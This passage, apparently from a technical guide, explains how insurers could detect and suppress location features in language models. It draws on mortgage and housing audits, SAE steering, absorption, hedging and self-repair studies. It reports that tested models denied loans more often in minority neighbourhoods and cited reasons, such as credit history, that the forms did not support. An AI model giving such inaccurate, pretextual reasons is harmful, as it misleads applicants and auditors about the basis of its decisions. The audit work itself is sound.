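The burglary figures should worry a home insurer, because the model's answers tended to put European regions in the wrong order while its activations contained a fairly good ranking. An insurer therefore can't establish that a model lacks information about local crime by asking it. These regions are large, though, and some of the result may reflect differences between countries. The prompt also named the statistic, and for regions the probe did less well when the prompt contained only the place name.

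Models may know much less about locations within a city. Chu and colleagues gave three recent open models the coordinates of spots in Los Angeles and London and asked for descriptions. Descriptions from two of the models were worse than ones drawn at random from local listings. When the researchers clustered the models' activations and plotted them on a map of the city, the clusters were scattered almost at random. After further training on the listings, the models wrote much better descriptions, and probes could recover coordinates from their activations more accurately. An insurer that trains a model on its own claims could unintentionally teach it similar local geography, because claims records pair addresses with descriptions of houses.

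### How many features carry a place

A probe that predicts latitude well doesn't prove that the model has a latitude feature. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the model might only have a yes-or-no feature for each country, and the probe could multiply each feature by that country's latitude and add up the results. The probe would then have learned the latitudes in training, while the model represented only which country each place is in. Such a probe would put both Paris and Lyon in the middle of France.

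To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with a whole country, state or borough left out, then tested them on the missing area. Guessing scores 0.5 on their error measure. For the largest model, the error on world places rose from 0.07 to 0.16, so the probe could still roughly locate the missing countries. In New York the error rose from 0.26 to 0.43, which is not much better than guessing. Within a city, this model may have represented places more as a list of neighbourhoods than as a map. Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that models represent a place by its nearest reference points at several scales, and that larger models add finer scales, down to neighbourhoods.

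They also found that some neurons, the individual units of the network, tracked the location of cities and natural landmarks fairly well on their own. They treat this result as a lower limit on what the model represents, because they expect its features to be spread over many neurons.

Some evidence suggests that models use at least part of this information. *More than Correlation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2023) found that altering the activations of two older models changed their output, according to Buckmann and colleagues. *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching* (De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) copied activations from one run of a model into another and measured how far the output moved. The study put 249 British place names into sentences for Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. One version placed the town "near" a city, and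 the others placed it a stated distance away, from five miles to a thousand. Copying activations from the "near" version had a strong effect at the end of the number, in the early layers, and a weaker, more diffuse effect at the words "miles from". The results are preliminary and concern distance rather than districts, but they give no reason to expect that geography is stored in one spot.

The feature labelled "high-risk districts" in the running case is therefore probably one of several that carry information about location. Nobody has counted these features for even one district, and the number may well vary between districts. The model might have a separate feature for a famous neighbourhood but represent an obscure one only as a combination of county, housing type and income.

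### A mortgage audit that changed only the neighbourhood

A model can hold all this information without using it in a decision. *Hidden in the Reasons*, a University of Washington study, tested whether models do use it, with real American mortgage applications from 2023. The applications were for ordinary home-purchase loans in California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas. The sample included only applications that lenders had denied, which let the researchers compare the models' reasons with the lenders' official ones.

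Each application came from a census tract, a small area used for population statistics, where at least half of the residents were Black or Hispanic or at least 30 percent were Asian. The researchers looked for a mostly White tract in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level, then made a second version of the application. The applicant's income, loan amount, debts and loan-to-value ratio stayed the same. The only two lines that changed were the tract's income relative to the metropolitan area and its percentage of minority residents. Four models assessed both versions in each of the 8,373 pairs under four prompts, for a total of 267,936 evaluations.

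With no instruction about fairness, Llama-3.1-8B denied the minority-area version more often in all 15 combinations of state and racial group. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Hispanic areas in New York, where it denied 54.7 percent of the minority-area versions and 34.0 percent of the White-area ones. Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a version of that model trained further on financial text, had statistically significant gaps in 13 combinations, and Qwen2.5-7B had smaller ones in 11. The researchers tested significance with McNemar's test, which considers only the pairs that received different decisions. Mistral-7B had almost no gap. Its only significant differences were for Black areas in Georgia and Illinois, and neither exceeded 2.3 points.

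The motor insurance experiment described earlier showed that any unfamiliar line in a description can raise the predicted claim frequency. That effect can't explain these gaps, because both versions of an application contained the same lines with different numbers.

The models also gave a reason for each denial, chosen from the nine standard codes that American lenders report. The researchers compared these reasons only in pairs where the model denied both versions. Llama-3.1 cited collateral more often in the minority-area version in 13 of the 15 combinations. For Hispanic areas in New York, it cited collateral in 39.7 percent of denials, compared with 25.4 percent for the White-area versions. But the loan-to-value ratio, the only direct measure of collateral on the form, was the same in both versions. The finance model cited credit history for 52.6 percent of denials in Black areas of Georgia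 and 45.9 percent in the matched White areas, although the form contained no credit information.

Mistral is the most useful case for an insurer because an audit of its decisions alone would have found very little. It denied 20.9 percent of each version for Hispanic areas in New York. Yet it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the minority-area denials and 2.56 for the others, and it chose the code "Other" in 51.3 percent of the minority-area denials and 7.7 percent of the others. Applicants can't address "Other" the way they can address a debt ratio, and American lending rules require lenders to give specific reasons.

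The comparison with the lenders' reasons makes it less likely that the models learned these patterns from real lending. The overlap was poor for all four models, and for three of them it was slightly worse in the minority-area versions. When the neighbourhood changed, most of the reasons a model added were not ones the lender had given for that applicant.

The size of the gaps is less certain. The form had no credit score, savings or employment history, so the two lines about the area made up a quarter of the information. A fuller application might have reduced their influence. All four models were also small (7 or 8 billion parameters), and lenders are more likely to use larger ones.

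### Telling the model to ignore the neighbourhood

An insurer that finds a location effect could tell the model not to use location, which is much easier than editing its activations. The mortgage researchers tried three such instructions. The "soft" instruction asked for fair decisions that complied with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The "explicit" one told the model to use only the applicant's finances and named neighbourhood characteristics as something not to use. The "role" one told the model it was a fair lending examiner and that any influence of neighbourhood demographics was illegal. The table gives the average gap in denial rates between the two versions, in percentage points.

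| Instruction | Llama-3.1 | Finance model | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Soft | 10.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Explicit | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Role | 14.1 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

The explicit instruction worked best, but it reduced the gap substantially only in Llama-3.1, where nearly half of it remained. Qwen's gap rose from 4.1 to 4.6 points, a change too small to draw much from. Its increase to 6.8 under the soft instruction is more likely to be meaningful. The examiner role widened the gap for three of the four models. The researchers suggest this may be because mentioning demographics draws the model's attention to them without stopping it from using them.

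Llama-3.1's reasons changed along with its decisions under the explicit instruction. The difference in how often it cited collateral disappeared from all 13 combinations where it had been significant. A difference in how often it cited credit history, which had not been significant anywhere, appeared in 10 combinations. In Illinois, the model now cited credit history in 56.8 percent of denials for Asian areas and 44.3 percent for White areas. Part of this shift may have occurred because the instruction also changed which applications the model denied in both versions. But a different mix of applicants can't explain why the model cited credit history at different rates for two versions of the same applications.

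This is a clear example of dependence on location changing its form. However, the researchers gave the models an instruction rather than editing their features, so the result doesn't show that suppression would have the same effect. They examined only what the models wrote, whereas a separate mortgage study has measured signals of race inside the network.

Under the soft instruction, Qwen's reasons became vaguer. It gave fewer reasons for denials in Black areas of Illinois than in the matched White areas (4.39 against 5.21), which reversed the original pattern. But it chose "Other" for 68.1 percent of the denials in Black areas, compared with 41.7 percent in the White areas. Across all four models, the number of combinations in which "Other" was used significantly more for minority areas rose from 20 to 35 under the soft instruction and to 29 under the examiner role. It fell to 15 under the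 explicit instruction. An insurer that relies on a prompt would do better to name the forbidden factor than to ask for fairness in general.

These prompt results are weaker evidence than the original gaps because the researchers used one fixed chat format for all four models instead of the format each model was trained on. The fairness instructions were in the opening instructions, and the chat format can change how much those instructions affect a model's answers.

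### What models associate with a zip code

The mortgage prompt stated the percentage of minority residents, so the audit doesn't show whether a model would supply that information itself if it saw only a zip code. Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026) come closer to answering this in *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, an audit for the National Fair Housing Alliance, an American civil rights organisation. They asked seven models to act as an estate agent and suggest five zip codes to a homebuyer moving from another state. The prompt described the buyer as Black, Hispanic or White, or left race out, and contained nothing about who lives where. The models had no internet access.

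The audit covered Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles and New York. The basic prompt gave only the city and the buyer's race. A second prompt added one of four sets of preferences, such as good schools and a sense of safety, or a tight budget and a short commute. A third also included an instruction to infer the buyer's priorities before answering. The researchers ran each combination 20 times, for a total of 2,880 runs per model and 20,160 overall. They then calculated the rank correlation between how often a model recommended a zip code and the share of its residents who belonged to the buyer's group.

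For Black buyers in Los Angeles, the basic prompt produced correlations of 0.90 for Mistral Large, 0.60 for GPT-4o and 0.57 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. The models probably learned to associate zip codes with the race of their residents during training. If a model has this association, an insurer can't keep race out of a decision by leaving area statistics off the form. The correlations don't show whether a model uses the association when it assesses risk, but in the medical triage study, a zip code alone changed one model's urgency ratings.

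Most models did not steer most buyers. Of 84 possible combinations of model, city and racial group, 18 had a significant correlation under the basic prompt, 25 with preferences added and 20 with inferred priorities. Chance alone would produce about four under each prompt, so the pattern is real, but any single correlation could be due to chance. Samad and colleagues conclude that models tend to steer more when given context. That may be right, but the prompts with preferences also had four times as many runs, which makes weak correlations easier to detect.

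Steering seemed to depend on the type of preference a family stated. In Chicago, GPT-4o and Claude sent Black families who wanted good schools, safety and a sense of community to mostly Black zip codes on the South Side, often ones with low incomes and high unemployment. Other families with the same request mostly got zip codes on the North Side. Requests about budget and commuting time produced little steering outside Houston. By analogy, asking a model for an overall impression of risk might give location more influence than asking about the roof and the wiring, though nobody has tested this in insurance.

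The researchers tried to reduce steering by asking the models to infer the buyer's priorities, with mixed results. The correlations for Black buyers often weakened. For Hispanic buyers, steering disappeared in Chicago, but in New York the models now steered them away from Hispanic areas instead of towards them. In Houston, no model's recommendations to Black buyers were still significantly correlated with the share of Black residents, but when the researchers compared the same recommendations with the share of White residents, they found significant steering of Black and Hispanic buyers towards mostly White zip codes.

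All seven models are several generations old, and newer ones may behave differently. The differences between cities are probably the more lasting finding for an insurer. Under the basic prompt, three models steered Black buyers towards Black areas of Los Angeles, but only one did so in each of the other cities, with a different model doing so in Chicago, Houston and New York. A test that compares Parkhill with Millside may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model treats two districts in another city.

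## What changes when one feature is suppressed

To suppress a feature, analysts change the model's activations along one direction at one layer, then let the run continue. Information about location in other directions remains, and later layers can still use it. How much remains depends on the kind of edit and on how much of the concept of location the feature covers.

### The edit step by step

For each token in the text, a language model keeps a list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. Here, x is this list at the layer chosen for analysis. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, studied the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet because they expected it to contain abstract concepts.

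The SAE first encodes x as a much longer list, z:

z = σ(x W_enc + b_enc)

The SAE learns the weights W_enc and b_enc during training, and σ sets small values to zero. Each number in z corresponds to one entry, such as "high-risk districts", and almost all of these numbers are zero for any given token. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million entries, and on average fewer than 300 were active per token.

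The SAE then decodes z into an approximation of x:

x̂ = z W_dec + b_dec

Each entry k has its own row in W_dec. This row, w_k, is the direction that the entry contributes when it is active. The approximation is not exact, so the analysts keep the reconstruction error:

e = x − x̂

They now replace z_k, the value of the "high-risk districts" entry, with a value α of their choice. They leave the other entries alone, decode the altered list z′ and add back the error:

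x′ = x̂(z′) + e

The rest of the model runs on x′ instead of x. *Steering LLMs?* makes this substitution at every token, whether or not the concept appears there.

Most of the calculation cancels out. The original and altered lists differ only in entry k, so the whole edit comes down to:

x′ = x + (α − z_k) w_k

Suppression therefore moves x along a single direction, by an amount that depends on how active the entry was. If the entry was already zero for a token, setting it to zero changes nothing, even if that token is the name of a street in Millside.

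Adding back e prevents the edit from damaging everything that the SAE reconstructs badly, but it also carries information past the edit. The SAEs in *Scaling Monosemanticity* explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, so up to 35 percent was in the error. Some of the error could concern location, especially for obscure places, because the same study found that an SAE needs more entries to represent rarer concepts. An SAE with an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge may well have none for Millside. A bigger SAE might not solve this completely. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that Engels and colleagues found that some SAE error can't be broken down into directions. The analysts can train a probe on e alone to test whether the error reveals the district.

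The effect of suppressing a feature also depends on the layer. Chanin and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of a word. After layer 17, changing the activations at the word itself had little effect, because the model had already copied the letter to the last token of the prompt. Changing the activations only at the address tokens could similarly have little effect if the model has already copied the location to later tokens.

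### Zero, average, constant or projection

The analysts could set the entry to zero or to its average value, add the same constant to every application, or project out the direction, which removes the part of x that lies along it.

In a hypothetical example, w is the direction of the "high-risk districts" entry, scaled to length 1. The analysts measure how far x extends along w, written x·w, and get 5.0 for a Millside application and 1.0 for a Parkhill one. The SAE gives the entry a value of 3.0 for Millside and 0 for Parkhill, so the entry's average value is 1.5 if half of the applications come from each district.

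| Edit | Result | Millside | Parkhill | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | x | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Entry set to zero | x − z_k w | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Entry set to its average | x + (1.5 − z_k) w | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Constant of −3 added | x − 3w | 2.0 | −2.0 | 4.0 |
| Direction projected out | x − (x·w) w | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Setting the entry to zero removes only the 3.0 that the encoder detected. The Parkhill application measures 1.0 although its entry is inactive, because the directions in an SAE are not at right angles, so another feature, perhaps one for terraced housing, can point partly along w. The Millside application has the same background of 1.0, plus another 1.0 that the encoder did not detect.

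Setting the entry to its average leaves the same difference between districts but keeps the overall level at its original 3.0. This is usually safer for a model with thresholds in its later layers. As in the earlier worked example, setting the location term to zero can shift everyone's score and change how many applications the insurer refuses.

Adding a constant removes no information, because it shifts both applications' activations by the same amount and a probe could tell them apart as easily as before. The edit can still change the gap between their scores, since later layers don't respond in proportion to their input, but the change would come from pushing the model into a different state rather than from hiding the district. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) warns that adding a constant may produce internal states that are extreme or "ungrammatical" for the model.

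Projection is the only one of these edits that makes the two applications identical along w. It also removes the background of 1.0, which may have been useful information about the building, and leaves most of any other location feature intact. If a postcode feature has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with w (where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle), projecting out w leaves 87 percent of that feature's length.

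### Why one entry may cover only part of a district

All of these edits depend on the analysts having the right direction. An SAE's training doesn't reward having exactly one entry for each concept a person might name, so the entries may not match those concepts one to one.

The simplest case is splitting, where a concept that takes one entry in a small SAE takes several in a larger one. Chanin and colleagues found an SAE with one entry for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". A larger SAE might also have separate entries for Millside's postcodes, its streets and its reputation for burglary, and suppressing one would leave the others active. Splits are fairly easy to find. The researchers trained a probe on the best entry, then on the best two, and so on, and counted a split whenever an extra entry clearly improved the probe. The insurer could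 run the same test with districts instead of letters.

#### Absorption by narrower entries

Absorption is harder to notice, because the general entry looks correct until it fails on particular words. It arises when one concept implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S". An accurate description of "short" would activate both entries, but the SAE can use one fewer by building the "starts with S" direction into the "short" entry and leaving the general entry inactive for that word. Training favours this because the reconstruction is just as good with fewer active entries.

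Chanin and colleagues first showed this in a toy model with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature could occur only with another, more general feature, the entry for the general feature switched off whenever the specific one was present.

The researchers then found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. One entry identified words starting with S quite well, but it was inactive on "short", and a more specific entry was active instead. The "short" entry's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the main entry's was, but the "short" entry was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of first-letter information. Setting it to zero strongly reduced the model's tendency to give the right letter. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the entry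 and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. So the model was getting the first letter from an entry that appeared to be about something else.

A general "Millside" entry could miss cases in the same way. Suppose the SAE also has an entry for Millside Station that has absorbed the district. When an applicant mentions the station, the general entry stays at zero, so suppressing it does nothing. The analysts might test the edit on addresses that say "Millside", see the paired gap fall, and not notice that the edit fails on applications that mention the station.

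Absorption occurred in every SAE the researchers tested on language models, including hundreds of publicly available ones. It was more common in larger SAEs and in those with fewer active entries. Their measure probably underestimates absorption because it counts only cases where the main entries are completely inactive and one other entry clearly dominates. The evidence comes from spelling, though, and nobody has measured how often absorption occurs for districts.

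#### Mixing of correlated features

Making the SAE smaller reduces absorption but causes a problem that Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call hedging. In *Feature Hedging*, they studied SAEs with too few entries to represent every concept separately. If two concepts are correlated and only one has an entry, that entry tends to include part of the other.

The paper's simplest toy model has two features and one entry. In an insurance version with the same probabilities, 30 percent of applications mention only Millside, 10 percent mention both Millside and the old tram depot, and the rest mention neither. Each feature has length 1, and the two are at right angles.

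An entry that represents only Millside reconstructs the first group perfectly but misses the depot in the second, for an average squared error of 0.10. If the entry's direction instead includes 0.3 parts of the depot for each part of Millside, the error rises from 0 to about 0.08 in the first group but falls from 1 to about 0.45 in the second. The average is then (0.3 × 0.08) + (0.1 × 0.45), or about 0.07. The mixed entry represents neither concept exactly, but training selects it because its error is lower.

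This mixture might even help the insurer, since suppressing the entry would also remove part of the model's representation of the depot. But it does harm when the correlated fact is one the model should use. If Millside's houses tend to have old wiring, a "Millside" entry may include part of the representation of wiring, and suppressing it would make the model worse at recognising a real fire risk. If the SAE has an entry for old wiring but none for Millside, the wiring entry may include part of the representation of the district. The analysts would have good reason not to suppress that entry, because the model should use wiring to assess fire risk.

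Features that rarely occur together can also mix. In the toy model, the entry for one feature included a negative amount of the other. Most applications that mention Millside don't mention Parkhill, so a "Millside" entry might point towards Millside and slightly away from Parkhill. Subtracting it from a Millside application would add a little of Parkhill.

In the toy experiments, a strong enough penalty on active entries prevented the mixing when the two features were positively correlated but could each occur alone. The penalty didn't help when one feature implied the other or when they were negatively correlated. An SAE with enough entries for both features recovered them correctly when they were correlated, positively or negatively, but neither implied the other.

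To look for hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new entries to trained SAEs, continued the training, and measured whether the old entries lost parts that matched the new ones. SAEs with 4,096 entries or fewer showed much more hedging than larger ones, but every SAE showed some, including those with 65,536 entries. Chanin and colleagues didn't test larger SAEs, or any model above about 2 billion parameters.

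An insurer can't avoid both problems just by choosing the right SAE size, because larger SAEs have more absorption and smaller ones have more hedging. A newer design, the matryoshka SAE, trains small SAEs nested inside larger ones so that the general entries have to work without the specific ones. This reduces absorption but increases hedging, because the innermost SAEs are very small. Chanin and colleagues improved several measures of quality by giving the inner SAEs less weight in training, though they don't expect this to eliminate either problem.

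#### Different training runs and repeated labels

The list of entries also depends on the training run. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reports that Paulo and Belrose, and separately Leask and colleagues, found that nearly identical training procedures produce different sets of features. One SAE may therefore have an entry for "high-risk districts" while another SAE for the same model has no close match. If a regulator's expert trained a second SAE and found no such entry, that alone would not show that the insurer was wrong, but it would be a reason to define the edit by its measured effect on decisions rather than by an entry's number and name.

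Labels are also a problem because many features can fit the same one. McCann examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand in two small models. Of these, 82.1 percent shared their exact label with at least one other feature, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". On average, knowing a feature's label still left the equivalent of about seven equally likely candidates.

These figures probably overstate the problem for a single SAE, because the collection combines two models and many layers, and its most common labels concern grammar, where the same few descriptions recur. Still, an analyst who searches for "location" or "urban areas" should expect several matches, and the first may not be the feature that affects the risk score. McCann proposes testing whether a label can separate texts that activate one feature from texts that activate a similar one. The insurer would check whether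 "high-risk districts" distinguishes its feature from similar ones for poverty, crime or inner-city housing.

Even a unique label may describe only the examples that activate a feature most strongly. Templeton and colleagues found that the highest activations of their Golden Gate Bridge feature were almost all references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges and tourist attractions. But according to *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, most of the feature's activations are unrelated to the bridge. Both can be true if weak activations are much more common than strong ones. Weak activations matter less for suppression than their frequency suggests, because setting an entry to zero removes only the value it had. But their effects could add up over a long application in which many words activate the entry slightly.

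### Anthropic's test of 29 features

The best-known demonstration of steering also used the Golden Gate Bridge feature. When Templeton and colleagues set it to ten times its normal maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. When they set a feature for coding errors to a large negative value, the model predicted the output of a program containing a bug as if the bug had been fixed. These individual examples didn't show whether steering would reliably change decisions.

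In an October 2024 follow-up, Anthropic researchers chose 29 features related to social bias and political ideology from the millions in the SAE and measured the effects of steering them. They steered each feature by adding a constant, varying the strength from −20 to 20, where 0 left the model unchanged. None of the features represented a district. The closest one listed in the appendix by Durmus and colleagues was for Asian ethnicity, countries and culture.

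Accuracy on MMLU and PubMedQA, two tests of general ability, stayed fairly stable at steering strengths between −5 and 5 and fell sharply beyond that range, with similar limits for all 29 features. In the nurse example mentioned earlier, the "gender bias awareness" feature was steered at increasing strengths. At 0, the model gave completions with both "he" and "she". At 5, it used "she" and added a remark about the history of nursing. At 12, well outside this range, it wrote about primary school teachers instead of completing the sentence.

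The researchers measured bias with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that can reveal reliance on stereotypes. Moving the "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10 percent, although the label might suggest the score would fall. The same change raised the age bias score by 13 percent, even though the feature doesn't necessarily activate on text about age.

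The mismatch was even clearer on the political questions. Over the same range, a feature for opposition to abortion increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percent, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs changed it by only 3.9 percent.

Strengthening a feature for neutrality and impartiality lowered bias scores in all nine BBQ categories, with a slight loss of accuracy on the BBQ questions. A feature for multiple perspectives also tended to lower bias in all nine, without that loss. At a strength of 5, it reduced age bias by 17 percent and disability bias by 7 percent. The insurer could try strengthening a feature for impartial assessment instead of suppressing one for location. But this would leave the location information in place, and the model could still use it where the strengthened feature had too little effect.

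Anthropic attributes the mismatches to researchers choosing features by the texts that activate them, which may not show how the features affect the output. In an SAE, the encoder weights determine when an entry activates, the direction w_k determines what it adds, and later layers determine how that addition affects the answer. A label based on activating texts describes only the first step. The "high-risk districts" entry might raise risk scores, make the model more likely to mention burglary, or help it recognise that the district is irrelevant. In the last case, suppressing the entry could widen the gap between Millside and Parkhill. The analysts can only determine the effect of suppression by running the edited model on real applications.

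The study is limited as evidence about suppression because it added constants rather than setting features to zero, used multiple-choice questions with only ten samples each, and covered a tiny fraction of the available features. Prompts can also have side effects. In the appendix, Durmus and colleagues gave the model instructions about abortion, and its share of anti-immigration answers was 16.3 percent when the instruction generally supported abortion rights and 51.45 percent when it generally opposed them. An insurer that switches from editing features to writing prompts will still have to check for unintended effects.

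### How well SAE steering works now

Early benchmark results for SAE steering were poor. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared ways to make Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B include a given concept in their answers. They used 500 concepts and ordinary instructions, and another language model rated each answer on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score runs from 0 to 2 and is 0 if the answer fails completely on any of the three.

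| Method | Average steering score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.165 |

Difference in means is the simplest way to find a direction. The analyst subtracts the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. When tested on pairs of texts, one with the concept and one without, this method scored the text with the concept higher about 94 percent of the time, compared with about 70 percent for SAE entries chosen by their labels. The method needs labelled examples, which the insurer can supply because it already knows every applicant's district.

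Wu and colleagues attribute at least part of the weak SAE result to bad labels, since an entry can't introduce a concept it doesn't represent. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) tested this explanation by instead choosing entries that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on others. The posts came from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions by topic. The paper also filtered for entries likely to affect the output and tuned the steering strength for each one.

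With entries chosen this way, SAE steering of Gemma-2-9B came close to the LoRA score from AxBench and matched it for several forums, though prompting was still better. Part of the gain may have come from simpler concepts, since prompting also scored higher on the new labels than on the old ones. But SAE steering nearly caught up with prompting on whether the concept appeared in the answer, which is hard to explain unless the new labels were also more accurate. The researchers could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the SAEs available for it.

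In one example, Jørgensen and Hansen increased a "China" feature and asked the model what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. It replied with a guide to Beijing, which earned full marks for the concept and none for following the instruction. They call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production than in research.

AxBench, which both studies used, measures how well a method adds a concept, but the insurer wants to remove one. That requires blocking every path by which the model could use it. Some evidence on removal is favourable. Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which SAEs offered the best available trade-off for preventing a model from writing regular expressions (search patterns for text) in code. However, regular expressions are a narrower target than a district, and it is easy to see in the output whether the edit has worked.

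The selection method from *Steering LLMs?* would suit the insurer well, with districts in place of forum tags, and would probably find a better entry than a search by label. However, when Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose SAE entries, the entries' accuracy at ranking texts rose from about 70 to 92 percent, but their steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. An entry that identifies Millside applicants almost perfectly could therefore still have little effect on their risk scores.

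## How the signal can persist or return after the edit

Even if the analysts find and suppress an entry that affects the risk score, the address remains in the application and everything the model has learned about Millside remains in its weights. The score may therefore still depend on location through a route the edit did not block, through compensation by other parts of the model, or through later relearning.

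### Routes the edit leaves open

Each layer adds to a token's list of numbers, called its activations, and passes on most of what was already there. A postcode's activations in layer 20 therefore still contain much of what identified it in layer 1. Layers also copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, using an operation called attention.

Later layers can recover location after an edit. If the analysts suppress the "high-risk districts" feature in layer 20 at every token, the activations passed to layer 21 still contain the postcode, and layer 21 or a later layer can use it to work out the district again. If they suppress the feature only at the last token, where the model produces the score, later layers can also attend to the unedited activations at the address.

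*Amnesic Probing* (2020) measured this kind of recovery for parts of speech. The study removed part-of-speech information from one layer of a language model, then trained new probes on all the later layers. When the information was removed from one of the first seven layers, these probes were only about 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than probes on the unedited model. Later layers recovered less of the information when it was removed from a higher layer.

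The removal method was crude. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that in two of three cases, deleting random directions affected the model's main task more than this method did. Newer methods passed the same check. Some of the accuracy that the probes lost may therefore reflect general damage, in which case the later layers recovered even more than measured.

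A postcode largely determines the district, much as a word largely determines its part of speech, so a late layer could plausibly recover the district from the postcode alone. Inferring Millside from a mention of the old tram depot takes more steps, and a late edit may leave too few layers to repeat them.

One response is to edit every layer. *LEACE* (2023) does this in order, fitting each edit to activations changed by the earlier edits. Fitting all the edits to the unedited model and applying them together might leave some of the concept in place, because an edit in one layer changes the activations in every later layer.

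Edits can also miss the signal because information moves between tokens, as it did when Gemma 2 2B had to name a word's first letter. Garg and Beck studied how models still reach the right answer when words in the prompt are deleted, replaced or misspelled (*Spontaneous Context Restoration*, 2026). They copied activations from the undamaged prompt into the damaged run, one position at a time. In the first layer of a small ten-layer model trained on number sequences, this changed the output about 20 times as much at a damaged position as at an intact one. By the fourth or fifth layer, copying had a larger effect at the intact positions, and in the late layers nearly all of the effect came from the last token. Larger pretrained models showed the same shift, at depths that varied with the task.

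Even if an insurer blanks out the district's name, the model may infer it from the surrounding text. Garg and Beck's models often filled gaps this way, but they became less accurate as more of the prompt was damaged. Garg and Beck also always left the answer itself intact, so a model might do worse at recovering a missing district.

If a model writes an assessment before giving a score, location can also affect the score through that text, because each word the model writes becomes input for what it writes next. For example, if the assessment mentions frequent burglaries nearby, the score can depend on that mention even when the location feature is set to zero.

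### Compensation within a single run

Researchers discovered compensation, which they call self-repair, when they removed parts of models to find out what those parts did and the output often changed less than they expected. They measure it with logits, the scores a model gives each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. A component's direct effect is what it adds to the right answer's logit when everything else stays fixed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an attention head, one kind of component, with a direct effect of 0.5. If removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3.

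Later layers can restore much of the signal that an edit removes. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. At middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Part of this came from later attention layers, which contributed more than usual. The rest came from MLP layers, which process each token separately. MLP layers normally lower the logit of the leading answer, and they lowered it less when the signal for that answer was weaker.

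#### Backup heads

The best-studied case is a sentence about Mary and John in which John gives a drink to someone, and the model has to supply the name "Mary". In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, three attention heads are mainly responsible for supplying the name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three reduces the margin between the right and wrong names by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the heads' separate effects would suggest.

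Backups explain only part of the repair in this task. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 percent of it to two other heads, which normally lower the logit of whatever name the model is about to give. Once the main heads are gone, these two have less to suppress, so they lower the logit less.

A backup can look unimportant until the main component is gone. Gong and colleagues therefore measured each head's effect with the three main heads present and again with them removed, then ranked heads by how much the effect grew. Given one backup head and one other head, this ranking put the backup higher 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model and 50 percent for guessing. The insurer could similarly suppress "high-risk districts" and then retest its other candidate features, including any that seemed harmless before.

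#### Normalisation

Before a model produces its output, it divides the activations by a measure of their overall size. Removing a component usually makes the activations smaller, so the division scales up everything that remains. If r is the old size divided by the new one, then for a component in the last layer:

Change in logit = (r − 1) × original logit + r × change in direct effect

In a hypothetical case, the original logit is 10, the removed head's direct effect was 0.5, and the rescaling factor r is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so the rescaling makes up more than a third of the loss. Rushing and Nanda found that normalisation offset around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. They also found that setting a component's output to zero can greatly change the size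 of the activations, which is another reason to set a feature to its average instead.

#### Counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like a model's response to damage was mostly already happening before the edit. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found that one or two neurons in each model carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then gradually weakened and reversed the signal in these neurons. Of 81 directions that could respond, 68 did so reliably and roughly in proportion to the change. Sixteen of these passed the signal on. The other 52 were counterweights, which already opposed the signal in the unedited model and opposed it less as it weakened.

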